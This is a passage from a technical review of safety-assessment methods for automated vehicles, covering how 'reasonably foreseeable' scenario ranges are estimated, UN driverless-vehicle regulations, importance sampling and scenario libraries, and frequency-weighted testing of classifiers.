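These thresholds do not depend on how often such cut-ins happen. The rule for following another vehicle doesn't depend on frequency either. If nobody has cut in, the automated vehicle must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can. Rules like these are easy to check, but someone has to write one for every category. For situations without a fixed rule, the regulation requires manufacturers to generate scenarios that cover "reasonably foreseeable critical situations" in the ODD, so someone still has to decide which situations are foreseeable.

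### Putting a number on "foreseeable"

De Gelder and Op den Camp, who work at the Dutch research organisation TNO, answer it with a frequency. They call a situation reasonably foreseeable if it is likely enough to occur in an hour of driving, and let the user of the method choose the threshold, ε (epsilon). Their method has three steps:

1. List the scenario categories that belong to the ODD.
2. Estimate the *exposure* E[n] for each category, which is the expected number of such events per hour of driving.
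3. Estimate how the parameters of those events vary, and choose a range that leaves out only ε events per hour.

Writing x for the parameters of an event, the range has to satisfy

E[n] × (1 − P(x in range)) = ε

The left-hand side is the number of events per hour multiplied by the share that falls outside the range. This is the excluded probability, measured per hour and for one category at a time.

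The data came from 20 experienced drivers, who each drove a 50 km route six times in a car with three radars and a camera. The route included city streets, rural roads and highways, and the drives produced 63 hours of recordings. Software attached tags such as "changing lane" and "leading vehicle" to the surrounding traffic, then searched for the combinations that define each category. It found 297 cut-ins, 1,300 cases of a leading vehicle braking, and 291 cases of the car approaching a slower vehicle.

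The exposure to cut-ins is 297/63 = 4.71 per hour. At ε = 0.1 per hour, or one excluded cut-in every ten hours of driving, the range must contain 1 − 0.1/4.71 = 97.88% of all cut-ins. At ε = 0.01 per hour, it must contain 99.79%.

To turn those percentages into limits, they need the probability distribution of three quantities: the gap when the other car moves in, the automated car's own speed, and the ratio of the other car's speed to it. They use kernel density estimation, which averages kernels centred on the N recorded events:

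f(x) = (1/(N hᵈ)) Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ)/h)

Here K is the bell-shaped kernel, h is its width and d is the number of parameters. Unlike the kernels that the German Aerospace Center used to reconstruct an ODD, these add up to a probability and all have the same width. De Gelder and Op den Camp choose the width by leaving out each event in turn and checking how well the remaining events predict it. They also apply the method to the logarithm of the gap, so that negative gaps have zero probability.

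At ε = 0.1, the reasonably foreseeable range covers gaps from 3.14 m to 120 m, automated-car speeds up to 50 m/s, and speed ratios from 0.70 to 2.00. A cut-in at less than 70% of the automated car's speed therefore counts as not reasonably foreseeable. At ε = 0.01, the shortest gap falls to 0.90 m and the lowest ratio to 0.10, while the other limits do not change.

The equation fixes how many events to leave out but not which ones, and the three parameters have six limits between them, so many ranges satisfy it, as De Gelder and Op den Camp note. The range they report for ε = 0.1 leaves out the cut-ins with the shortest gaps and the slowest intruders, which are the most dangerous. A range that kept those and left out an equal number of cut-ins by faster cars far ahead would also satisfy the equation and be much more useful for testing.

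The range also limits each parameter separately, without accounting for relations between them. At ε = 0.01, its most extreme combination includes a car traveling at 3 m/s that cuts in 90 cm ahead of a car traveling at 30 m/s. The gap would close in about 0.03 seconds. The slower car could hardly have changed lanes without first being hit from behind, so the ODD's ontology should exclude this combination.

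### How far to trust the limits

De Gelder and Op den Camp provide a useful check on their own method, because they estimate some of the limits in a second way. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with rare, large values. It shows that, under mild conditions, the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold u follow roughly one family of curves, called the generalized Pareto distribution:

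G(z) = 1 − (1 + γz/β)^(−1/γ)

The shape γ and the scale β come from the data. The upper limit then follows from

E[n] × P(x > u) × (1 − G(limit − u)) = ε

For a braking leading vehicle, the threshold u is an average deceleration of 1.18 m/s², which a tenth of the recorded cases exceed. The exposure is 20.6 cases per hour, so about 2.06 cases per hour are above the threshold. At ε = 0.1, the limit must exclude about 4.8% of these cases, so it is 2.34 m/s². The kernel method gives a limit of 3.01 m/s² from the same recordings.

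| Limit | ε per hour | Kernel estimate | Extreme value estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading vehicle brakes: highest average deceleration | 0.1 | 3.01 m/s² | 2.34 m/s² |
| | 0.01 | 5.41 m/s² | 3.36 m/s² |
| Cut-in: lowest speed ratio | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Approaching a slower vehicle: lowest speed ratio | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

The kernel estimate gives the wider range in every row. This is probably partly because the kernel ranges limit several parameters at once, while the extreme value ranges limit only one. Another probable reason is that De Gelder and Op den Camp smooth the logarithm of the deceleration, so the kernel around the hardest recorded braking spreads further upwards than downwards.

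The fitted Pareto curve implies that a leading vehicle would brake harder than 5.41 m/s² about once in 5,000 hours, while the kernel estimate is compatible with once in 100 hours. A developer could reasonably choose either method, and the choice could greatly change the set of tests.

Sixty-three hours of driving are too few to set the stricter limit reliably. At ε = 0.1, about six of the 297 recorded cut-ins should fall outside the range, which is few but enough to work with. At ε = 0.01, the expected number is 0.6, so the limit lies at or beyond the most extreme event on record, and its position depends mostly on the shape of the chosen curve. De Gelder and Op den Camp acknowledge that they chose the bell shape only for convenience. Extreme value theory gives a better reason for its curve, but the shape must still be estimated from a tenth of the events. As a rule of thumb, they suggest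 collecting roughly 1/ε hours of data, which for the stricter threshold means 100 hours rather than the 63 they had.

De Gelder and Op den Camp also say that a large fleet might need a much lower threshold than 0.01. At that level, a fleet that drives a million hours would meet 10,000 excluded events from a single category, and an ODD may need dozens of categories. With 50 categories at 0.01 each, a car would meet an excluded event every two hours on average, not counting situations that nobody put on the list. They leave finding all the categories to future work.

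The European Commission's regulation gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative target for introducing these vehicles. If just one in 100,000 of the events excluded at ε = 0.01 killed someone, a single category would account for all the deaths the target allows. Nobody knows the true proportion, and a car that brakes sensibly will handle most excluded events safely. But a threshold chosen to suit 63 hours of data is far from enough to show that the target has been met.

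Expert knowledge can supply some of what the recordings lack. De Gelder and Op den Camp assume that the leading vehicle's speed follows a smooth wave as it brakes, which makes its peak deceleration about 1.57 times the average. Their extreme value limit of 3.36 m/s² then corresponds to a peak of 5.3 m/s², well short of an emergency stop on a dry road. By this estimate, an emergency stop by the car ahead is not reasonably foreseeable at a threshold of one in 100 hours. Driving instructors would reject that conclusion, and it conflicts with the European Commission's rule about full braking. Here it is better to base the limit on what a car's brakes can do than on what 20 drivers encountered.

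The recordings must also match the ODD. These recordings came from one route, in daylight and good weather, and de Gelder and Op den Camp say that a substantially different ODD would need extra arguments. How the recording car is driven may also matter. Leaving a long gap encourages other drivers to cut in, so a cautious automated car could meet more cut-ins than the people whose driving data its designers used.

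The alternatives also rest on assumptions. De Gelder and Op den Camp compare their method with earlier work by Nakamura and colleagues, who assumed that the parameters are independent and follow a particular family of curves between preset limits. Those assumptions would have produced different ranges from the same recordings. De Gelder and Op den Camp admit that they can't objectively say which ranges are better, because nobody knows the correct answer.

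### What an attentive driver could prevent

A crash may be unavoidable even in a foreseeable situation. For example, a cut-in at the edge of the range for ε = 0.1 has a gap of 3.14 m and a speed ratio of 0.70. If the automated car is doing 30 m/s, the gap closes at 9 m/s and disappears in 0.35 seconds. At that closing speed, the European formula requires a vehicle to avoid the crash only if it has at least 1.0 second.

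UN Regulation 157 sets this boundary using "the simulated performance of a skilled and attentive human driver". De Gelder and Op den Camp built their simulated driver from a standard model of how drivers follow the car in front. The original model never crashes, because it reacts instantly and brakes as hard as necessary. They made it more like a human driver by adding a random reaction time averaging 0.92 seconds, limiting braking to 6 m/s², and removing any response to things more than 150 m away.

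They then estimated how often this driver crashes across each category of situation. In 10,000 simulated events per category, drawn from the estimated distributions, the driver crashed 24 times in cut-ins, 9 times behind braking vehicles and never when approaching slower ones. They got more precise estimates by sampling dangerous cases more often and correcting for the oversampling. The crash probabilities were 0.00206 per cut-in, 0.00078 per braking event and 0.0000026 per approach to a slower vehicle. An automated car with lower crash probabilities in every category might then count as safer than an attentive human.

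These figures look too high. Multiplied by the exposures, they imply that the simulated driver crashes about once every 100 hours because of cut-ins, and about once every 60 hours behind braking vehicles. Real drivers go thousands of hours between crashes. Either the estimated distributions contain too many extreme events, or the simulated driver is much worse than a real one, who would often leave more room or steer away. If the simulated driver is the problem, the benchmark is too easy for the automated car to beat. De Gelder and Op den Camp intended the study as a proof of concept, and say that using the method for a real approval would require evidence that the simulated driver is realistic.

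An average over a category also allows trade-offs. A car could do better than the human driver in most cut-ins and still hit someone in a cut-in that the human driver would have handled easily. De Gelder and Op den Camp leave open whether authorities and the public would accept this. As an alternative, they judge each concrete scenario separately. They repeat the simulation with different reaction times until they are 99% sure whether the human driver crashes more or less than half the time. This takes at least seven runs, and they stop at 100 if the answer is still unclear.

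If the leading vehicle loses 85% of its speed at an average deceleration of 5 m/s², the crash is preventable when both vehicles started at 10 or 20 m/s, but not at 30 m/s or more. For cut-ins at 10 m/s, every crash is preventable if the gap is over 20 m. This standard is closer to what most people would mean by a preventable crash. It is also tougher, and de Gelder and Op den Camp worry that meeting it could delay cars that would already make the roads safer overall.

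#### When the description changes the verdict

All of this assumes that a few numbers are enough to describe a traffic situation. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) tested that assumption in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* and found that it often fails. UN Regulation 157 gives no reason for its choice of scenario parameters, and De Gelder and Op den Camp list their own 2023 paper among the studies that also gave none.

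They took real manoeuvres from drone videos of German motorways: 362 cut-ins, 819 cut-outs (where the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower one) and 482 cases of hard braking. They simulated each as recorded, then again in simplified form. The videos contained no crashes or near-crashes, so they ran every manoeuvre ten times with following distances from 2 seconds down to 0.2 seconds. Four driver models, all meant to represent the skilled and attentive human, took the place of the following car. In the recorded versions, they crashed this many times:

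| Driver model | Braking (4,820 runs) | Cut-in (3,620 runs) | Cut-out (8,190 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes below a time-to-collision limit, from the text of UN Regulation 157 | 2,202 | 349 | 195 |
| "Careful and competent" driver, from its appendix | 1,303 | 538 | 65 |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 6 | 266 | 21 |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 15 | 387 | 23 |

The very short following distances make crashes far more common than in real traffic, but the models still differ widely. In the braking runs, one model of an attentive driver crashes 46% of the time and another about 0.1% of the time. The two models from the regulation do not account for the vehicle ahead slowing down, and brake only once the time to collision has fallen below a limit, which is often too late. The other two react earlier. The same crash may therefore be classed as unpreventable or as the automated car's fault, depending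 on which model an authority picks.

Simplifying the manoeuvres changed the results again. The regulation describes a braking vehicle by its starting speed, final speed and average deceleration. Tests that used only those three values missed many of the crashes that occurred with the recorded braking, and a smooth braking curve like the one in the 2023 study also reproduced the crashes poorly. A system could therefore pass the simplified test and crash in the situation the test is supposed to represent. For cut-ins, treating the lane change as instantaneous gave the following car less time to react and mostly produced false alarms, which are crashes that did not occur with the recorded manoeuvre.

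More detailed descriptions usually gave better results. For cut-ins, it helped to include the other car's acceleration. For braking, the best results in every case came from five numbers that a statistical technique extracted from the recorded motion. But each extra number makes the probability distribution harder to estimate, and 297 cut-ins are already few for estimating a distribution over three numbers. The extracted numbers also have no simple physical meaning, so an expert would struggle to say which values are plausible, and a regulator would struggle to write them into a rule.

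De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend that UN Regulation 157 require manufacturers to justify their choice of parameters for the system, the type of scenario and the measure of success. They also suggest replaying some recorded manoeuvres alongside the simplified ones, which seems an easy safeguard to add. The comparison still depends on the simulator. A more detailed simulator, such as one that modelled rain, would probably need more parameters.

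### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum responsible for vehicle standards adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two versions with a shared technical basis. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals, such as Japan and the members of the European Union. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides how much of it to write into its own law.

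UN Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, had expected it to take effect in about a month.

The rules rely much less on fixed tests than the European thresholds for cut-ins do. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft that went to the vote, describes four elements that matter here:

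- **The ODD.** The rules cover systems that do all of the driving within a defined ODD, including those that sometimes require a person to take over.
- **Foreseeable scenarios.** Regulators audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis to see whether it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions.
- **The safety case.** The manufacturer has to set out claims, arguments and evidence that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The evidence should come from simulation, test tracks and real roads.
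- **In-service reporting.** After release, the manufacturer has to monitor the system and report significant safety events to the authorities.

This appears to let the manufacturer choose ε, while an auditor accepts or rejects the reasoning. That is more flexible than a fixed limit and suits an ODD that nobody anticipated when writing the rules. But two manufacturers could exclude quite different events and both gain approval if they persuade their auditors.

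Guidance might narrow the differences. GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises a draft that covers how to define an ODD, how to structure a safety case, and which occurrences are serious enough to report. Regulators expect to vote on the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also records that regulators set up a task force in September 2026 on exchanging information relevant to scenarios. If manufacturers shared recordings through an exchange like this, they could estimate how often much rarer events occur than any of them could alone.

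Reports of near misses could help too, because they accumulate faster than reports of crashes. In October 2026, the European Commission presented the UN group with a test of warning measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and the time to collision scored 0.832. Those are good scores for such simple measures, but they don't show that a fleet with few near misses will also have few deaths.

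### Testing on the public

In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) argues that this kind of regulation moves part of the testing onto public roads. Eriksson writes about the 2022 European regulation rather than the newer UN rules, but both combine an ODD, scenario tests and monitoring after release. Eriksson accepts that laboratory tests cannot fully verify how an automated car will behave in open traffic, but objects that regulators have responded by erasing the boundary between testing and deployment. In Eriksson's account, approval leaves the uncertainties unresolved, and both the rules and the technology are adjusted after the cars are on sale, which makes the public subjects of "a continuously extended laboratory".

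The European regulation gives this some support. A manufacturer may depart from the listed scenario parameters if it documents its assumptions and backs them with data from in-service monitoring, which can only come from vehicles already on the road. The amount of driving needed to demonstrate safety also supports this. Showing by observation alone, with 95% confidence, that a system causes no more than 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour would take about 30 million hours without a death, or more than two years for a fleet of 1,500 cars driving day and night.

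Some of the missing knowledge can come from cars driven by people. De Gelder and Op den Camp measured cut-ins this way, and longer recordings would reduce the guesswork about rare events without exposing anyone to an unproven system. But such recordings can't show how other people will behave around a driverless car, or how the car will respond to something its designers left out. Those questions are hard to answer without some testing in real traffic.

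Eriksson's criticism is therefore mostly about who bears the remaining uncertainty and whether they agreed to it. It does not show that approved cars are more dangerous than the human drivers they replace, and the European regulation counts an increase in risk over comparable human driving as unreasonable. One practical protection is to keep the experiment small, and since 2022 the European Union has limited these vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type each year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift that limit, starting with cars that park themselves. Their ODD is a parking area and their top speed is 30 km/h. The amendment requires them to avoid all collisions with anything in their path, with no exception for a cut-in that leaves too little time.

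## Weighting tests by frequency and danger

De Gelder and Op den Camp's foreseeable range has a sharp cutoff, so testers run a cut-in just inside it and ignore one just outside. An alternative is to keep every situation that can occur and choose how often to test each one. Testers can match how often situations really occur, so that the test score predicts performance in real use. Or they can test dangerous situations more often than they occur and correct the score for this afterwards.

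Wiesbrock uses an example to show why the frequencies matter. A developer promises that a classifier will correctly tell dogs from cats in 90% of pictures taken in Germany. The classifier is right on 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who chooses 100 dogs and 900 cats would measure an accuracy of 94% and accept the classifier. Another who chooses 900 dogs and 100 cats would measure 86% and reject it, although both ran their tests correctly. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so 1,000 random pictures would show about 429 dogs and 571 cats, and the accuracy would be 90.7%.

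Even the last figure depends on the assumption that dogs and cats appear on camera in the same ratio as Germans own them. A camera facing a pavement would probably record more dogs, because people walk them, and its accuracy would be closer to 85%. Testers need to know how often each input reaches the system, which can differ from how common the object is.

### From expert knowledge to a test set

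For two animals, one ratio is enough. A driverless train meets combinations of weather, track, signals and road traffic, and nobody has a table of how often each combination occurs. Wiesbrock's method computes one from simpler facts:

1. Experts write an ontology, here a structured list of what can occur and with which properties. They divide each property into classes, such as calm, weak, moderate and strong wind. One class from each property makes an abstract test case.
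2. They give the frequency of each class on its own, ignoring all the other properties. These are called marginal frequencies, and weather services or railway institutes can often supply them.
3. They state which properties depend on each other. Some dependencies are logical, such as no snow in warm weather. Others are looser, such as high-speed lines having longer and straighter sections than urban ones.
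4. A program computes the joint distribution, which is the frequency of every combination.
5. The program draws test cases at random from that distribution and fills in exact values. A "fast" train, defined as one travelling at 50 to 150 km/h, might become a train at 87 km/h.

The fourth step is the least obvious. Suppose it snows 5% of the time and the weather is cold 30% of the time. If snow and temperature were independent, 3.5% of the test cases (0.05 × 0.7) would show snow in warm weather. Once the experts rule out that combination, only one distribution matches both frequencies: 5% cold with snow, 25% cold without snow, and 70% warm without snow.

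With more classes, many tables fit the marginal frequencies, so the program needs a rule for choosing one. For a loose dependency, the expert draws a curve, such as the typical temperature F(t) at each time of day t. The program then picks the joint distribution that minimises the average distance |T − F(t)| between the temperature T and the curve while matching the marginal frequencies. This is an optimal transport problem. The solution usually follows the curve too closely, so the expert can add noise, which moves some probability to neighbouring classes without changing the marginal frequencies.

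Experts need to supply much less for this than for a full table of conditional probabilities, in which splitting one class in two could change many entries. But the amount of noise is mostly a matter of judgement, whereas an expert can look up how often fog occurs. The noise setting determines how often unusual combinations appear, such as fog when the sun is high, and these may be the ones that cause trouble. Wiesbrock's railway example also leaves out all dependencies between moving vehicles, including how drivers slow down as they approach a level crossing. The example shows how to build such a model, but Wiesbrock leaves an in-depth trial on a real AI system to later work.

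Some earlier evidence suggests that rough frequencies help. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) describes an experiment with a network that recognizes attributes of pedestrians, for which the developers reported an accuracy of about 95.5%. A test set with equal numbers from every class gave a clearly different figure. Test sets that followed the marginal frequencies came closer, and it made little difference whether those frequencies came from the dataset or from public statistics and the experimenters' own experience. Adding dependencies brought the figure closer still. However, all the test images came from the network's own training data, so the experiment shows only that estimated frequencies can reproduce the developers' figure, which may differ from the accuracy on a real street.

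Wiesbrock argues against combinatorial test sets, such as pairwise ones, for the same reason. Such a set has roughly as many long-snouted cats as short-snouted ones, so its pass rate does not describe any real population of cats. In another experiment, Wiesbrock and Großmann tested an object detector on sets that covered all pairs, triples and groups of four labels. The sets became less like the training data as the coverage requirement rose. This is a good argument against treating the pass rate on a combinatorial set as a measure of accuracy.

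Testers can also correct for an unrepresentative test set by reweighting it. They assign each test to a class, then multiply the test's result by that class's share in real use divided by its share in the test set. For the tester with 100 dogs, each dog counts 0.429/0.1 = 4.29 times and each cat 0.571/0.9 = 0.63 times, which gives the right figure of 90.7%. This result is less precise than one would expect from 1,000 pictures, because the 100 dogs now carry 43% of the weight. Reweighting fails if a class that occurs in real use has no tests.

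### When to stop testing

A representative sample also allows testers to decide in advance how many tests are enough. Let p₀ be the highest acceptable failure rate and p the rate that the developer expects, which Wiesbrock sets at half of p₀. Testers choose two risks: α, the chance of rejecting a system whose failure rate is really p, and β, the chance of accepting one whose rate is really p₀. The number of tests is then

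n ≥ (z₁₋α √(p(1−p)) + z₁₋β √(p₀(1−p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²

The z values come from the bell curve, and each is 1.645 if both risks are 5%. For a required accuracy of 99%, p₀ is 0.01 and p is 0.005. The square roots are then 0.0995 and 0.0705, so n is (1.645 × 0.170)²/0.005², or about 3,130 tests. The system passes if it fails no more than 22 of them.

With the same two risks and a small p₀, the formula simplifies to about 31.5/p₀. Wiesbrock mentions a requirement that a train detect 99.9999% of people on the track. Demonstrating that would take about 31.5 million test scenes with a person in them. That is too many to photograph, so Wiesbrock recommends combining the method with simulation.

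The formula also controls only an average. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a detector is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly the permitted rate, even though the detector misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often. Wiesbrock proposes applying the limit to each group and drawing a separate set of tests for each. By the formula above, each group would need more than three billion tests.

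### Testing dangerous cases more often

Importance sampling reduces these numbers by using reweighting deliberately. Let f(x) be the frequency of situation x on the road and g(x) its frequency in the tests. Testers choose g so that dangerous situations are common, then count each crash as f(x)/g(x) of a crash:

crash rate ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ C(xᵢ) f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)

Here C is 1 if the test ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. A situation that testers run 500 times too often counts for 1/500 as much each time, so the estimate is correct on average for any g that is above zero wherever f is.

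Suppose one cut-in in 1,000 is very close. A car crashes in 10% of the close ones and in none of the gentle ones, so its true crash rate is 0.0001 per cut-in. Testers run 1,000 simulations and make half of them close cut-ins.

| | Gentle cut-ins | Close cut-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Share on the road, f | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Share in the tests, g | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight, f/g | 1.998 | 0.002 |
| Number of tests | 500 | 500 |
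| Expected crashes | 0 | 50 |

The estimate is 50 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0001, which is correct. Its standard error is about 14% of its value. Sampling cut-ins at random at their natural frequency would take about 526,000 simulations to reach the same precision.

The best choice of g would be proportional to f(x) multiplied by the chance that the car crashes in x. Every test would then end in a crash with the same weight, and the estimate would have no random error. But testers who knew each of those chances would already know the crash rate. In practice, testers estimate the danger with a substitute vehicle, usually a simple mathematical model of a human driver.

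### Scenario libraries

Feng, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, applied this to cut-ins. They took 414,770 recorded cut-ins from a large driving study in Michigan and described each by the gap between the two cars and the difference in their speeds. They divided gaps of up to 90 m into steps of 2 m, and speed differences from −20 to 10 m/s into steps of 0.4 m/s. That makes 45 × 76 = 3,420 scenarios. (The paper prints 47 × 76, which would be 3,572, but its total of 3,420 is consistent with the stated ranges.)

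They scored each scenario by multiplying its frequency by the chance that a substitute vehicle would crash in it. Exactly a tenth of the grid, 342 scenarios, scored above 1/3,420 and formed the library of critical scenarios. They drew 90% of the tests from the library in proportion to the scores and spread the other 10% evenly over the remaining 3,078 scenarios. The main difference from a hard cut is that a scenario wrongly given a low score can still be tested.

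The substitute did not behave exactly like the car under test, so Feng and colleagues also tried correcting it along the way. After 50 initial tests, they fitted a statistical model of where the two differed, used it to choose the most informative next test, and updated the library after each result. They compared how many tests each approach needed to estimate the crash rate to within 20%:

- 190,000 with cut-ins at their natural frequency
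- 2,090 with the fixed library
- 121 with the corrected library, including the 100 tests used to correct it

These are large savings, but the problem was an easy one for the method. Each scenario took only two numbers to describe, and the car was a simple simulation of cruise control with emergency braking. Feng and colleagues say that correcting the library in more complex scenarios is still an open problem.

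### From single manoeuvres to whole trips

Testing a car on a library of cut-ins doesn't show how it handles a whole trip. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) extended importance sampling to continuous traffic. They estimated that demonstrating safety in a lifelike simulation would take hundreds of millions of miles, and reduced this by having surrounding cars occasionally make a dangerous manoeuvre. Without such a reduction, estimating a crash rate to within 20% at 95% confidence requires about 96 crashes, or 32 million miles at the human rate of three crashes per million miles.

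Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the current version of the method in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. They first build a simulation of normal traffic from recordings of human drivers. The recordings contain very few crashes, so the researchers give each simulated driver a small chance of temporarily overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles. They then adjust the rates of these errors until the simulation produces the same mix of crash types as real accident records.

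At each moment, the simulator calculates the natural probability of each action the nearby vehicles could take next. It multiplies that probability by the chance that the action would lead to a crash, which it estimates with a model of a human driver in place of the car under test. It then makes dangerous actions more likely for the most threatening vehicle and keeps the natural probabilities for the others. To weight a run, the simulator divides the natural probability of each action taken by the probability it used, then multiplies these ratios together. Actions with unchanged probabilities contribute a factor of one. If the simulator raises the chance of one cut-in from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 and changes nothing else, a crash that follows the cut-in counts as a thousandth of a crash.

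In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware, an open-source driving system. They simulated about 3,500 laps of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, with traffic lights, roundabouts and an unprotected left turn. They estimated Autoware's crash rate at 3.01 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

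Liu and colleagues say the method speeds up testing by orders of magnitude, but a car that crashes this often is not a hard test of the method. At that rate, 96 crashes would take only about 32,000 miles of ordinary simulation. The savings matter most for a car about as safe as a human driver, and Autoware was far less safe.

The laps also revealed faults nobody had thought to look for. In one small roundabout, Autoware sometimes froze when another car edged in while entering. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular relative position, so a list of standard scenarios would probably have missed it. The developers fixed it after Liu and colleagues reported it.

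Liu and colleagues also ran a separate test that ignores frequency. They chose cases for 14 basic skills by how hard the car would have to brake, leaving out trivial cases and those in which no driver could avoid a crash. Autoware passed six of the 14. It crashed in 79% of runs in which a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk. Testers can use that rate to judge whether the car has a skill, but not to estimate how often it would hit pedestrians in service, because they selected the cases for their difficulty.

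Commercial systems fail less often, which makes the targeted search more valuable. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in a simulated cut-in. They added errors to the truck's perception of where the other vehicle was. Random errors caused no crashes in 2,000 runs. They also tried two methods that learn which errors are dangerous. One caused a crash in 94.6% of 300 runs, but with very improbable errors. The other caused nine crashes in 300 runs, with much more plausible errors. In four of those nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash, so Warner and colleagues attribute only five to the planner.

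Warner and colleagues assumed errors as large as a safety specification would allow, so a sensor that meets the specification should do no worse. This is a reasonable way to find faults to fix. But they did not measure how often each error occurs on a real truck, so there is no f(x) with which to correct the results. The study does not estimate a crash rate, despite its title.

### What can go wrong

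An error in the frequency model carries over to the estimated crash rate. In the cut-in example, if close cut-ins are really twice as common as the testers believe, the true crash rate is twice their estimate. Running more simulations only makes the wrong estimate more precise. These errors can be large. The two curves that de Gelder and Op den Camp fitted to the same 63 hours of driving differed by a factor of about 50 on how often a leading car brakes very hard.

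How often a situation occurs can also depend on the car under test, which a library based on human driving doesn't account for. Liu and colleagues' simulation handles this better because the surrounding drivers respond to the car, so a car that lingers in their blind spots will get into dangerous situations more often. But the resulting frequencies will be realistic only if the simulated drivers respond to an automated car as real drivers would.

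The danger score can also be wrong if the substitute vehicle fails in different places from the real one. Suppose the car in the cut-in example also crashes in one gentle cut-in in 10,000, perhaps because its software misjudges an ordinary lane change. Gentle cut-ins are so common that this doubles its true crash rate, to about 0.0002. There is a 95% chance that none of the 500 gentle tests ends in a crash, in which case the testers would still report about 0.0001. If one did end in a crash, its weight of 1.998 would raise the estimate to about 0.002, ten times the true rate. The formula is still correct on average over many repetitions, but the estimate from a single run can be badly wrong.

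This worry is realistic. Liu and colleagues cite a study that found over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. With a score based on human drivers, most of the tests would go to other situations. Reserving more tests for apparently safe situations and correcting the substitute during testing both give some protection.

The problem is worse when testers can run very few tests. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* that importance sampling may be inaccurate with only five or ten tests. They instead search for a fixed set of scenarios that gives small errors across a range of substitute vehicles, and weight each test by the combined frequency of the scenarios closest to it. This method removes random sampling variation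 and gives an upper limit on the error, but the limit holds only if the real car resembles one of the substitutes.

Weighting cannot correct for a situation that is missing from the model. If nobody has put a fallen tree into the simulator, its frequency there is zero and no test will include one. Weighting makes the cutoff between likely and unlikely situations less sharp, but testers still need other methods, such as Good-Turing estimation, to judge how much the model has missed.

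### Whether the simulation matches the road

Almost all of these tests run in simulation, so their results depend on the simulator's accuracy. Liu and colleagues compared their simulator with Michigan accident records from 2016 to 2021. Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles and real ones 3.00 times. The rates are close, but they had already tuned the simulation to accident statistics, so the match is weaker evidence of accuracy than a successful prediction would be.

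A simulator that models human drivers accurately may still misrepresent the automated driving system. Liu and colleagues bypassed Autoware's perception and gave it the true position of every vehicle, so its crash rate excludes crashes caused by a camera missing something. They also drove a real car running Autoware on the test track among virtual vehicles and saw crashes like those in the simulation, but they again supplied the true positions. They name sensor realism and human behaviour as unsolved parts of the gap between simulation and road.

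In November 2026, Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported the release of ISO/PAS 34506, which gives regulators a common way to judge simulators. The standard sets out how to qualify a virtual test environment, including how well the simulation performs, how its developers built it and how testers use it. Manufacturers can use it to support the evidence they submit under UN Regulation 185, which requires them to show that their test environments are credible, but it does not replace the regulation's requirements.

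The standard should make it harder to rely on an unchecked simulator. Checking will be easiest for ordinary driving, where there are plenty of recordings for comparison, and much harder for rare crashes, which importance sampling produces most often but which have few recordings.

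## Deciding which images are valid tests of a classifier

Liu and colleagues left Autoware's cameras out of their tests. Testers rarely have enough photographs of unusual conditions to test the part of a system that interprets images, so researchers have written test generators, programs that make new images and keep the ones that a classifier gets wrong.

Many of these images are poor tests, because one of the easiest ways to make a classifier fail is to ruin the picture. The generator also has no label for the images it makes. It usually starts from an image with a known label, such as a handwritten 5, changes it slightly, and records a failure if the classifier stops answering 5. If the change turns the 5 into a 6, the classifier is right to answer 6, but the generator still records a failure. Software testers call this lack of a known correct answer the oracle problem.

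Riccio and Tonella call an input *valid* if someone who knows the domain can confidently assign it one of the task's labels. They distinguish this from a *realistic* input, which could plausibly arise where the system will be used. A digitally altered photograph of a dog may look nothing like a real dog and still obviously show an animal, so it is a valid input for an animal classifier but not a realistic one.

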